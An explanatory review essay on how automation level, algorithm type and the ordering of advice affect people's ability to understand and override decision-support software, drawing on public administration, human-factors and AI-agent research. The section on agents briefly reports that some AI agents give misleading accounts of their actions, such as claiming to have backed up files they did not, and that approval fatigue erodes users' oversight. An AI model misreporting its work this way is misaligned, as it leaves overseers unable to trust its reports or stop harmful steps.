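# How the degree of automation, the type of algorithm and the organisational scope of decision support affect human understanding and override

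## The three design variables and the human abilities they affect

Algorithmic decision support is software that flags, scores or ranks cases, or recommends an action, when a person has a part in the decision. A judge sees a score for how likely a defendant is to reoffend, a child protection worker sees a risk rating for a hotline call, and a police officer receives a patrol route. Hospitals and private firms use similar software. A member of staff typically remains responsible for the decision, and the organisation relies on that person to notice when the software gets a case wrong.

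Suppose a tax office has more returns than its inspectors can audit, so it brings in software. The software can pick whom to audit and leave the rest to the inspectors. It can also suggest a measure, which an inspector accepts or refuses. Or it can pick the taxpayer and impose the measure without an inspector. In the first two cases, an inspector can open the file and conclude that the software picked the wrong taxpayer, but in the third nobody has that job.

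The example appears in Peeters's *The agency of algorithms* (2020), a review of research on algorithms in public administration. Peeters examines how algorithms change the decisions of officials who use them, and how far a system's design allows those officials to understand and overrule it. "Agency" in the title means the influence software has on people's behaviour beyond the results it computes. A speed bump has agency in the same limited sense, because drivers slow down for it.

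In March 2020 Peeters searched two large databases, Web of Science and Scopus, for articles in public administration and policy journals with terms such as "automated decision-making" or "digital discretion" in the title or keywords, and then followed citations backwards and forwards from what turned up. This yielded 63 publications on the public sector, mostly from the preceding ten years. From them Peeters drew three design variables:

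- The degree of automation is how much of the work of gathering information, analysing it, choosing and acting the system does.
- The type of algorithm is, in this review, a choice between software that settles a person's rights or duties, such as entitlement to a benefit, and software that makes a prediction, such as the risk of fraud.
- The organisational scope is how far one system reaches: one official's task, a whole organisation's process, or several organisations at once.

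These variables affect people's ability to understand a system's output (transparency) and to depart from it (discretion). One can be high when the other is low. Peeters expects officials to find an automated administrative decision easier to understand than a prediction, but to have less room to depart from it.

### Two assumptions behind human review

People who call for a "human in the loop" usually assume that a transparent system lets people trace the steps to an output and so find errors in it, and that people with discretion will use that discretion to correct the errors they find. Peeters calls it a problematic leap to assume that people will actually use oversight and override because a system is designed to allow them. As of 2020, researchers had hardly tested this assumption in public administration.

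People may not use an override even when it works. Suppose the tax office gives its inspectors a button marked "reject". An inspector has a reason to press it only after coming to suspect that a flag is wrong, and there is seldom anything in the flag itself to raise that suspicion. The inspector has to find grounds for doubt in the file, and reading the file takes time in every case, including those where the software was right. An inspector who does find a doubt must then be willing to act on it. Wrongly overruling a good recommendation feels worse than following a bad one, because the inspector bears the blame alone instead of sharing it with the system. A French parliamentary report that Peeters cites makes this point about judges and police officers, who find it easier to go along with an algorithm than to defend a decision of their own.

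### Transparency and its obstacles

Transparency here means the ability of the people who work with a system to see and understand how it reached an output. Peeters finds several obstacles to it in the literature. One is that suppliers can treat the workings of their products as trade secrets, which critics have raised about tools for sentencing and probation. Another is that some systems process more data than any official could read. A third is that some models are hard to explain. Machine-learning software finds patterns in past data instead of following written rules, and those patterns may be too complex to put into words or may change as the software goes on learning.

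The obstacles need different remedies. A stricter purchasing contract can require a supplier to disclose a trade secret, but it cannot make a complex statistical pattern intelligible. Publishing the source code would do little to help a tax inspector who cannot read it, so some legal scholars argue for a right to a meaningful explanation instead. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021), an article on responsibility in organisations that use decision support, cites ethnographic work by Kolkman, who found transparency hard or impossible to attain even for people who work with models professionally.

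### Discretion, and where it goes when software arrives

Discretion is the room a person has, under the rules and in practice, to judge a case for themselves. An override, a human decision that departs from the system's output, is one use of discretion. The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in 1980 that public policy is largely what teachers, welfare workers and police officers make of it in their daily encounters, and he called such workers street-level bureaucrats. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) examines how computers changed that kind of work at two Dutch agencies over several decades.

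The first agency awarded student grants. Its officials originally decided for themselves who was gifted and poor enough to get one. They knew many of the students and sometimes phoned them to ask how they were doing. They could also be arbitrary. Officials gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for an education. This was a *street-level bureaucracy*, where caseworkers handle each case in full.

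Computers were introduced in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. But to automate one step, an organisation has to standardise the steps before it, so officials had less discretion each time automation was extended. By the early 1980s they could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. They were still formally responsible for each application, but in practice, Bovens and Zouridis write, they "merely pressed a button". A 1986 law completed the change to what Bovens and Zouridis call a *screen-level bureaucracy*. Clerks typed in forms, the computer decided, and a person assessed the application only if the student lodged an objection.

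Around 1996 the agency began to do without the clerks too, as students entered their own data and the computers drew on other agencies' records. In a *system-level bureaucracy*, software makes the individual decisions, and the remaining staff design and maintain the systems, manage production, or answer questions and complaints.

The handling of speeding fines changed in the same way, but faster. Before 1990, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a traffic sign had been missing. Under the new arrangement, a camera records the number plate and a central agency sends a fixed fine with no human assessment. A missing sign no longer affects the fine, because the law does not allow for it and the agency has no means of considering it. Legislators and software designers together removed the discretion, and restoring it would have required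 both groups.

In a system-level bureaucracy, the system's designers still exercise discretion when they turn a statute into a decision tree, because they have to choose definitions and settle what vague terms mean. Bovens and Zouridis regard these designers as the new policy makers. In their example, an administrative court rejected the way designers had built a rule on students' travel expenses into the grant system. A misreading of such a rule in the software affects every student to whom the rule applies, whereas a case worker's misreading affects only the cases that person handles.

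More discretion is not necessarily better. An official deciding on a student grant might be influenced by seeing the applicant arrive by car, while software would not take this into account. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research in which expert systems raised the legal quality of decisions. They limit their claim to large agencies that process thousands of cases under a legal framework, especially where the law has an if-then form. They leave open whether the same would happen in teaching, nursing or policing.

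### How people use the room they have

Design settles what a reviewer could do. What reviewers in fact do varies, and Peeters traces the variation to four sources.

*Bounded rationality* is the limit on how much information a person can take in and process. It leads people to misread outputs. Even well-trained practitioners mistake correlation for causation when they read offenders' risk scores, and judges infer that a "high risk" offender is "more to blame". It also limits attention. Lisanne Bainbridge, writing about industrial automation in 1983, argued that nobody can watch a display for more than half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. An official who clears routine cases on a screen is in a similar position.

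*Satisficing* means settling for what is good enough. An official may understand the system well and have every right to overrule it, but still treat its output as the default because the organisation rewards speed. Some child welfare workers in one US county felt tempted to adjust their own assessment of a call to match the system's score. Much of the other evidence on satisficing is weaker. The French report, for instance, gives a plausible account of what judges will find easy but no figures on what they did.

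Peeters uses *automation bias* to mean disproportionate trust in an algorithm's validity. In one face-matching experiment, people who received an algorithm's verdict became less accurate because they tended to follow it. A satisficing official and a trusting one both click "accept", so they look the same in the record of their decisions. More time per case might help the satisficing official without helping the trusting one.

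*Frontline work* has the opposite effect. Child protection professionals in New Zealand had reservations about scores they would have to answer for but could not explain to families. Canadian correctional workers sometimes overruled risk predictions and relied on their own expertise. Both groups have their own professional standards and deal with people whose cases are seldom routine.

Psychologists use some of these words differently. Most studies of automation bias define it by the error, whatever the cause. A person either follows wrong automated advice (an error of commission) or misses a problem because the system did not flag it (an error of omission). This definition is more useful for testing a system, because testers can count errors but have to infer trust. The cause is still in dispute. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish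 between explaining it as a mental shortcut and explaining it as overtrust. Peeters draws a similar distinction between satisficing and bias.

Complacency is a failure to monitor a system closely enough, usually because it has worked well so far. Researchers disagree about how separate it is from automation bias. Romeo and Conti (2025) use the two terms interchangeably in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies. It helps to treat complacency as the lax monitoring and automation bias as the wrong decision that may follow. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded in an earlier review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. They found that complacency occurred when people had other tasks to do at the same time, and that it affected experts as well as novices.

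Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. This partly conflicts with the main practical advice in Peeters, which is to train officials to supervise the algorithms they use. Training can help officials understand what a risk score means, and so reduce misreading. But given Parasuraman and Manzey's findings, an organisation should not expect the same training to keep officials alert through hundreds of cases a week.

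Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting algorithmic advice that is better than one's own judgement. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) introduced the name and reported five experiments. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers and forecast how well business school applicants had gone on to do. Depending on their group, they first saw 15 rounds of results from a statistical model, their own forecasts, both or neither. All then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay over ten further rounds. The model forecast better than people in every experiment. Yet people who had seen its results were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform a human, because they lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

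The participants in that experiment were mostly in their early twenties, and they chose a forecaster once for a whole series, whereas a tax inspector decides file by file. Still, the result shows that seeing errors can make people reject a system they would do better to follow, so staff will not necessarily learn to rely on a system sensibly just by seeing how it performs.

Snow, in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed officials about their algorithmic tools and found that most combined the tool with their own judgement. Fewer ignored the tool, and deference was rare. Interviews probably undercount deference, since few professionals will say that they simply follow the computer's advice. A 2020 study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, described by Adensamer and colleagues, provides firmer evidence. It examined call workers who screened reports of child maltreatment with the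 help of a tool that had accidentally been producing faulty scores. The scores influenced the workers, but the workers still made reasonable choices about which to accept and which to overrule.

### How far the evidence reaches

Few studies in 2020 had observed officials using algorithms, so Peeters drew on research on criminal justice, pilots and machine operators. The review does not cover private-sector uses. The three variables and four sources are best read as a well-informed list of factors to examine, because Peeters does not estimate how much each one matters.

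The literature has grown since, and Johansson (2025), in *Research on digital discretion*, covers 168 articles on how digital technology affects the autonomy of street-level bureaucrats. Northcott (2025), in *Automating street-level discretion*, still calls the extent of that influence unclear. This may be because the effect depends on the kind of work. Putri and Syahrina (2026), in *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, compared 21 empirical studies and found the greatest loss of discretion in highly standardised fields such as employment services, and the least in policing. The pattern fits the reservations of Bovens and Zouridis, but the sample contains four studies of employment services and only one of policing.

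The review also predates the spread of language models, which can write out their advice in fluent sentences. A model that drafts a case summary for an inspector neither applies fixed rules nor produces a risk score, so the variable for type of algorithm needs a third option.

### Four questions about a reviewer

Transparency and discretion are broad terms, and a system can provide part of either. For the person reviewing an output, they raise four questions: whether the reviewer can see the basis of the output, whether they can understand that basis, whether they can depart from the output in law and in practice, and whether they do so in the right cases.

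A tax inspector whose screen shows only the word "audit" cannot see the basis for the recommendation. If the screen shows a table of two hundred weighted factors, the inspector can see the basis but will probably not understand it. If rejecting a flag requires a supervisor's signature that takes a week to get, few inspectors with a full caseload will use their right to override.

The last question concerns appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose the software flags 1,000 taxpayers for audit and 100 of the flags are mistakes. A perfect inspector would reject exactly those 100. An inspector who rejects 100 flags at random would reject the same number, but would on average correct only ten mistakes and drop 90 audits that should have gone ahead.

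## Deciding how much of the decision to automate

The tax office could have its software pick taxpayers for audit, suggest a measure or impose one by itself. Most people would call all three automation, so a designer choosing between them needs more precise terms.

### Describing a system by stage and level

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, a monitor can call attention to an abnormal heartbeat, software can combine the symptoms into a diagnosis and recommend a treatment, and a pump can deliver the drug. A designer can automate each stage to a different extent, for example by leaving the diagnosis to software and the treatment entirely to the doctor.

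To describe the extent, engineers use a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978 for undersea robots. It applies most naturally to choosing and acting:

1. The person does everything without help.
2. The system lists all the options.
3. The system narrows the options to a few.
4. The system suggests one option.
5. The system carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
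6. The system gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The system acts, then tells the person.
8. The system acts, and tells the person only on request.
9. The system acts, and tells the person only if its own rules call for it.
10. The system acts without reference to the person.

Neighbouring levels can differ greatly in practice. If an inspector overlooks a penalty notice, the notice is delayed at level 5, where the inspector has to click "approve" before it goes out, but it is still sent at level 6, where it goes out at midnight unless the inspector objects.

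A system has a higher degree of automation if it covers later stages or reaches a higher level within a stage. Some systems can't be ranked this way. Suppose one product produces a full risk analysis and leaves the choice to the inspector, while another does only a rough analysis but suggests whom to audit. Nobody can say which is more automated, because there is no way to weigh stages against levels.

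Policy documents usually use a simpler distinction. A person is *in the loop* if the system cannot act without them, *on the loop* if the system acts by itself but the person can watch and intervene, and *out of the loop* if nobody reviews the individual case, as with the Dutch speeding fines described earlier. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to several fields that used it differently. In aviation it meant someone who prevents accidents, in debates on autonomous weapons someone who authorises an attack, and in machine learning someone whose corrections become training data. An organisation can therefore have a human in the loop in one of these senses but not in another.

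Three real systems show how much the label leaves out: the risk score for calls about child maltreatment, the Dutch student grant system after 1986, and an algorithm that Peru's environmental enforcement agency used to distribute cases among its legal analysts. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) tested the Peruvian algorithm in a field experiment.

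| System | Gathering | Analysis | Choice | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child maltreatment score | Call worker and software | Mostly software | Call worker | Call worker |
| Student grants after 1986 | Clerk types in the form | Software | Software | Software |
| Case assignment in Peru | Agency's case records | Software | Software proposes, head office picks | Staff hand out the lists |

People handle every case in each of these organisations, but their control over decisions differs. The call worker can disregard the score, while the grants clerk processes every form but makes no decisions. In Peru, an analyst does all the legal work on each case, but neither the analyst nor the team's manager has a say in which cases the analyst gets.

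The level of automation in the Peruvian system also differed between head office and the team managers. The agency generated a hundred candidate allocations and used the one with the highest projected productivity, so for head office the software supplied a set of options. The team managers, who had previously assigned the cases, had no part in the decision. A useful description therefore has to name the decision and the person as well as the level of automation.

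### Why help can make failures worse

The case for automating more is that software that is right most of the time saves effort and prevents mistakes. But when it is wrong, the person who should step in knows less about the current case and may be out of practice, because they have been doing less of the work. Psychologists call this trade-off the lumberjack effect. Wickens (2021) compares automation to a tree in a NASA talk, *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*.

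In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) worked out much of this reasoning for chemical plants and power stations. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rest. The operator also has to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator changes the setting of a process with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and corrects repeatedly. After months of watching a screen, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. The operator also needs more skill than usual during a takeover, because something has already gone wrong.

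Taking over also requires knowing what is going on, which psychologists call situation awareness. Operators of manual plants used to arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time. An official who has clicked through 80 acceptable recommendations and then gets a strange one is in a similar position, although the official can stop and read the file.

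Bainbridge calls it an impossible task for an operator to spot the wrong decisions of a computer that was installed because it decides better than the operator. The operator can at most judge whether the result looks acceptable. Requiring operators to keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

### What the experiments found

*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) summarises and defends the best-known attempt to measure the trade-off, a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. ("DOA" is degree of automation.) Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The original papers rarely reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysts ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated how closely the ranking by automation matched the ranking by performance.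 A correlation of +1 means that performance rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means that it fell with every step.

While the automation worked, people performed better with more of it (an average of +0.51 over 16 experiments). When it failed and they had to do the task by hand, people who had used more automation performed worse (−0.34 over nine experiments). Situation awareness and reported workload both fell as automation increased (−0.29 over 11 experiments and −0.24 over 12), though in some experiments workload rose.

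The effect was much stronger when automation went from only analysing information to also choosing or carrying out an action. In the six experiments that compared the two, the correlation was +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. A plausible reason is that people who have to choose for themselves keep thinking about the situation. For the tax office, moving from "here is what is odd about this return" to "audit this return" would therefore matter more than any improvement in the analysis.

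The evidence is thin for such a large claim. The figure of −0.90 comes from at most six experiments, and the participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. The main measure of failure was a complete breakdown, which everyone can see, whereas decision support usually fails by giving a wrong answer that looks like a right one. The meta-analysis measured this kind of failure only indirectly, by counting errors of omission and commission as signs of poor situation awareness.

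Each step up in automation seemed to bring some gain in routine work and some loss when the system failed. The team found no safe middle setting, which casts doubt on the popular idea that a medium degree of automation gives most of the benefit with few drawbacks.

### Does the trade-off hold for professionals?

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect on licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews carried out realistic procedures with different amounts of help from a computerised procedure system. More automation improved their situation awareness, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts a decline. The expected changes in workload and in performance after failures did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results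 from simple laboratory tasks to complex workplaces.

Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections. The most important is that the procedure system helping the crew kept working throughout the simulated failure, in which a valve in the plant's pressure relief system did not close. There is little reason to expect working support to make crews worse at handling a broken valve. The lumberjack effect is about the support itself failing, for instance by suggesting a wrong step.

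Wickens and colleagues also objected to the measure of situation awareness, which tested whether operators knew how important each reading was. An operator can know that the state of a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The study also did not measure routine performance, and its eight crews per condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. The crews' own ratings suggested that they felt less involved as automation increased, and Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had given this too little weight.

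In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point and kept their conclusion. In a related exchange, they argued that models based on how individuals process information may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that researchers should study the problems designers face.

Wickens and colleagues have the stronger argument about what failed. A simulator study in which the software was never wrong cannot show a tax office what its inspectors do when the software flags the wrong taxpayer. But Jamieson and Skraaning are right that the evidence for the trade-off comes mainly from students doing unfamiliar tasks. Professionals may keep their awareness by other means, such as talking to colleagues. It seems reasonable to treat the trade-off as a likely risk whose size in professional work is unknown.

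Newer evidence from driving gives some reason to take the risk seriously. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a Macquarie University study in which drivers using automation recognised hazards more slowly than those driving by hand, yet overestimated how aware and ready they were. If officials misjudge themselves in the same way, an organisation cannot find out by asking them whether they are paying attention.

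The older experiments also used simple machines that gave the same output for the same input. Macnamara (2026) argues that people may be more susceptible to advice from AI, because it adapts to new inputs and often imitates an expert. She cites research in which people favoured information from an AI over that from a human even when the AI was less accurate. The older results may therefore understate the problem, though this evidence does not show by how much.

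### An experiment on replacing managers

The experiment in Peru tested automation in a working public agency. Its analysts prepare sanctions against firms that break environmental rules, and a case lapses if they take too long. Team managers had always decided which analyst got which case. In 2023 the agency had a large backlog and had hired dozens of temporary analysts, so it developed an algorithm to assign the cases instead. The algorithm used each case's complexity and legal deadline, the expected time for each step and the analysts' capacity. It also suggested completion dates.

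Ferreira and Cermeño León tested the assignments and the dates separately. The algorithm first made a list of cases for every analyst. For a randomly chosen group, the agency erased the lists and asked managers to distribute those cases as they saw fit. In the final sample, 56 analysts worked on 833 cases that the algorithm had assigned, and 39 worked on 572 that managers had assigned. Some cases in both groups displayed a suggested date, which analysts were free to ignore.

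By the end of the year, analysts had finished 44.1% of the cases assigned by managers and 37.8% of those assigned by the algorithm. After adjusting for differences in sector, cases and analysts, Ferreira and Cermeño León estimate that the algorithm reduced timely completion by about 5 percentage points. A suggested date increased timely completion by about 4 points. They found no clear effect on fines or appeals, though they could observe these only for cases that had progressed far enough.

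The managers seem to have done better because they knew their staff. When managers assigned the cases, experienced analysts were about 15 percentage points more likely than others to receive a complex one. Under the algorithm the difference was only 3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The loss was also concentrated in complex cases, and for simple ones it made almost no difference whether a manager or the algorithm assigned them. Managers had learned from daily contact who wrote well, who knew the sector and who was reliable under pressure, and none of this was in the agency's database.

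The suggested dates helped only when managers had assigned the cases. In that situation, a case with a date was 5 to 6 percentage points more likely to finish on time than a case without one on the same analyst's list. Part of this difference may be due to analysts moving dated cases ahead of undated ones.

The estimates are imprecise. When the groups are randomly reshuffled, a difference at least this large appears about 7% of the time (p = 0.07). The agency cancelled some lists before the work began, reducing the managers' group from 46 lists to 39 but the algorithm's group only from 58 to 56. The managers also had fewer analysts to look after than usual, so they may have assigned cases more carefully.

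The experiment tested recommendations for when to do a case and full automation for who should do it. These are different decisions, so the results do not show that recommendations work better than full automation. The experiment did not test an algorithm that proposes an assignment and lets a manager change it. That arrangement might have combined the algorithm's use of deadlines with the manager's knowledge of the staff, or the managers might have accepted whatever the algorithm proposed.

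### Restricting the options

Designers can also leave the decision to a person but remove some of the options. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied this with 274 people who supervised a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten short flights in which something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI left all six actions available or greyed out all but four, two or one. In the first nine flights, the AI never removed the correct action. In the last, every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced a failure before answering questions about responsibility.

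People with only one available action made better and faster decisions than the other groups. They also felt less responsible for the crash, had less sense of having caused it, and felt they knew less about what had happened. Surprisingly, the other groups hardly differed from one another. Participants with two options were no more accurate than those with six and felt no less responsible. Perhaps most people could rule out the bad options themselves and had difficulty only with the last two, though the experiment did not test this.

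So safety improved only when the AI left participants a single option, and that AI was always right. If it had been wrong, they could have overridden it only by rejecting everything on the screen, which participants did in fewer than 2% of decisions across all groups. Faas and colleagues warn designers against keeping a token alternative to make a person feel responsible. They argue that it makes no sense to hold the person responsible for the outcome if the AI leaves one suitable and one unsuitable action.

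A tax office's software could grey out measures that the law does not allow without taking any judgement away from the inspector. But if it also greyed out "no audit" for taxpayers it rates as risky, it would replace the inspector's judgement, even though the file would still name the inspector as the decision-maker.

### Losing the skill to disagree

The effects described so far can appear within an afternoon. Over months or years, a person who no longer does a task may lose the ability to do it. Bainbridge noticed that the first generation of automated plants depended on operators who had learned the job by hand, and that their successors would not learn it that way. She doubted that classroom teaching could replace the experience, because people remember knowledge by using it and seeing the results.

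*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had begun to use AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel during an examination. It looked only at examinations that doctors carried out without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the clinics adopted the AI and in 22.4% of 648 examinations afterwards.

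If the AI caused the decline, the result is evidence against the idea that automating only the early stages preserves human skill. The software only pointed things out on a screen, and the doctor still held the instrument and made every decision. But the study compared two periods and had no group of clinics that never used the AI, so a heavier workload or a change in patients could also have lowered the rate. It also cannot show whether the doctors had lost a skill or were paying less attention on days without the AI. The remedy depends on which it was, since attention might return within a week but a lost skill might need retraining.

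Mitchell and colleagues collect similar concerns about language models. Beginners who delegate a task may never learn it well enough to supervise it. Experts also rely on AI too much, especially just outside their specialty, such as when an experienced programmer uses it to write code in an unfamiliar language.

As a remedy, Bainbridge suggested that operators practise by controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or by using a simulator if that was impossible. She added that the most reliable systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice from real failures. An office could do the equivalent by giving each inspector some returns every week without any flag or score. The inspectors would work more slowly on those returns and might make mistakes that the software would have prevented.

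### Agents that act between approvals

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a series of steps towards a goal. To fix a program, for example, it may read files, write code, run tests and change its plan several times. Many agents ask permission before certain actions, and at those points the user works at level 5 of the ten-level scale. Between requests, the agent may take dozens of steps at level 7 or above, and those steps largely determine what it will ask permission for.

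A request is therefore hard to judge in isolation. Letting an agent delete a folder is sensible if it has copied the contents elsewhere, but the contents will be lost if it only reported having done so. The user has to know what happened in the preceding steps to tell which is the case. But Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent produces its reasoning, plans and tool calls faster than anyone can read them. Some agents also give misleading accounts of what they did.

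Unlike a safety inspector, whose only job is to check, the user typically also wants the task finished. Someone who has approved 30 harmless requests while waiting for a result has good reason to approve the next one quickly. This is usually called approval fatigue. Developers also take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

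Mitchell and colleagues conclude that supervising AI agents weakens the abilities people need to supervise them. They add that this may also make the agents worse, because developers often train models on human feedback, and careless approval would then count as a sign of good work. Their position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, relies partly on older research into automation and partly on developers' descriptions of their own work. These descriptions make it credible that people stop reading what they approve, but they cannot show how often this happens.

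The share of harmful requests that a user stops is a better measure of oversight than how often the user approves requests or interrupts. If 99 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfectly attentive user approves 99% of all requests, and a user who never reads them approves 100%. A user who seldom interrupts may have stopped watching, or may have chosen tasks where little can go wrong.

Asking the user for permission less often may help. If an agent works on a copy of the files, it can make most changes without permission, because the user can discard them all at the end. The user then gets only a few requests, about actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a message or paying a bill. The designer still has to identify those actions correctly in advance, and harm can also come from a series of steps that each look harmless.

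### Choosing a degree

It helps to start with reversibility, because it determines whether a person needs to approve a decision before the system acts. A tax office can automatically send letters asking for missing documents and apologise for any mistakes. Seizing money from a bank account needs a person's approval first, because a refund three months later will not undo a missed rent payment. Reversibility also depends on the procedure for correcting errors. If the affected person does not know that software made the decision, or has to wait a year for an answer, a formally reversible decision is close to final.

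The available time limits what a person can contribute. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap, and manual control where the operator has several minutes to work out what is happening. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If none is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, nobody should build the process. Office work rarely moves that fast, but heavy caseloads can also leave people too little time. An inspector with 40 seconds for each file cannot investigate it, even if the law allows a month.

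Whether human review is worthwhile depends on how well reviewers tell mistaken flags from justified ones and on what each kind of error costs. Take again the software that flags 1,000 taxpayers, 100 of them by mistake. Suppose a mistaken audit costs 2,000 euros, dropping a justified one costs 1,000 euros, and reviewing a flag costs 20 euros. If inspectors catch 40 of the mistakes but also drop 45 justified audits, they save 80,000 euros and lose 45,000, and their time costs another 20,000. The review therefore saves 15,000 euros overall. If they catch only 30 mistakes and drop the same number of justified audits, it loses 5,000 euros. The calculation leaves out the harm to taxpayers' trust, among other things, but it shows that having a person check every case is not automatically the safer design.

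An organisation can vary the degree of automation with the circumstances. Johnson's *Teaming with Technology* pooled experiments on this approach, called adaptive automation, and found lower workload and moderate gains in performance and safety. The tax office might process routine returns automatically and send unusual ones to inspectors from the start. This works only if the software can recognise an unusual return, and a model may assign high confidence to the very cases it gets wrong.

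In deciding how much to automate, the most important and most easily overlooked consideration is probably what the person knows that the system does not. The Peruvian managers improved on the algorithm because they knew their analysts. An inspector who can telephone the taxpayer or visit the business has a similar advantage, so it makes sense to leave the choice with that inspector and use software to gather and analyse information. An inspector who sees only the data the software has already used, and only after its recommendation, has little basis for disagreeing. Requiring that inspector's approval may satisfy a legal duty to involve a human, but it will correct few mistakes. The office would do better to give the inspector another source of information, or to move the inspector to handling taxpayers' objections, which bring in new facts.

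## Deciding what the reviewer sees and when

Suppose two tax offices use the same software at level 4 of the ten-level scale, where the system suggests one option and the inspector decides. In the first office, the inspector opens a file and sees the word "audit" at the top of the screen. In the second, the inspector reads the return and enters a decision before the suggestion appears. The degree of automation is the same in both offices, but only the second inspector reads the return without knowing the software's suggestion.

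Designers also choose the form of the advice, such as a verdict, a percentage or a coloured light, and the label that tells the inspector where the advice came from. Each choice can affect how readily people depart from the advice, but a description by stage and level of automation leaves both out.

### Four ways to order the work

*Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2023), a systematic review, found that showing the advice first was the most common arrangement in the experiments it classified. This arrangement is quick because the reviewer starts from a finished proposal. Its weakness is anchoring, the tendency of a judgement to stay close to whatever answer came first. The advice also influences what the reviewer looks for. An inspector who reads "audit: undeclared rent" will look for rent and may miss an inflated deduction on the next page.

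Anchoring can be strong even among specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

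An office can instead ask for the inspector's own judgement first, then show the software's output and let the inspector revise that judgement. This preserves a judgement based on the file alone, but an inspector who has just entered "no audit" may feel committed to that answer and treat a conflicting output as a software error.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) measured how people resolve such conflicts, using ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. People with a view of their own mostly resisted the AI's advice, whether it was good or bad. When their answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they adopted the AI's answer in only 34% of cases. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 80% of cases.

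With advice on request, the inspector has to press a button to see the suggestion. Someone who has chosen to ask is perhaps more likely to read the answer with a question in mind. But people ask when they feel unsure, so an inspector who is confident but wrong won't ask. Inspectors may also get into the habit of pressing the button as soon as they open each file, which has the same effect as showing the advice first.

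The last option is to let the inspector decide and have the software interrupt with advice only if its own result differs or the case looks unusually uncertain. Because interruptions are rarer, the inspector has more reason to take each one seriously. But the inspector gets no warning about mistakes that the software also makes. And if most interruptions are pointless, people start dismissing them unread. *Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, mentions this "alert fatigue" among physicians.

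### Asking a second person

Berger and colleagues propose a version in which nobody sees the AI's advice. A person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, the decision stands. Otherwise, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer or reasoning.

To see why this might help, suppose an inspector and the software work separately to decide whether to audit each of 1,000 returns. The inspector is right on 70% of them and the software on 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They then agree on the right answer for 560 returns and on the wrong answer for 60. Only the inspector is right on 140, and only the software is right on 240.

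An inspector who sees the advice and behaves like the people in the ten datasets would keep 80% of their own 140 right answers (112) and adopt 34% of the software's 240 (about 82), for a total of 754 correct decisions. In the same data, the second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right, and rejected its answer in 47% of those where it was wrong. A second inspector who did the same would get about 170 of the 240 and 66 of the 140 right, for a total of 796.

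This requires 380 extra reviews. The software alone would also have got 800 right, so in this example accuracy by itself is no reason to involve inspectors.

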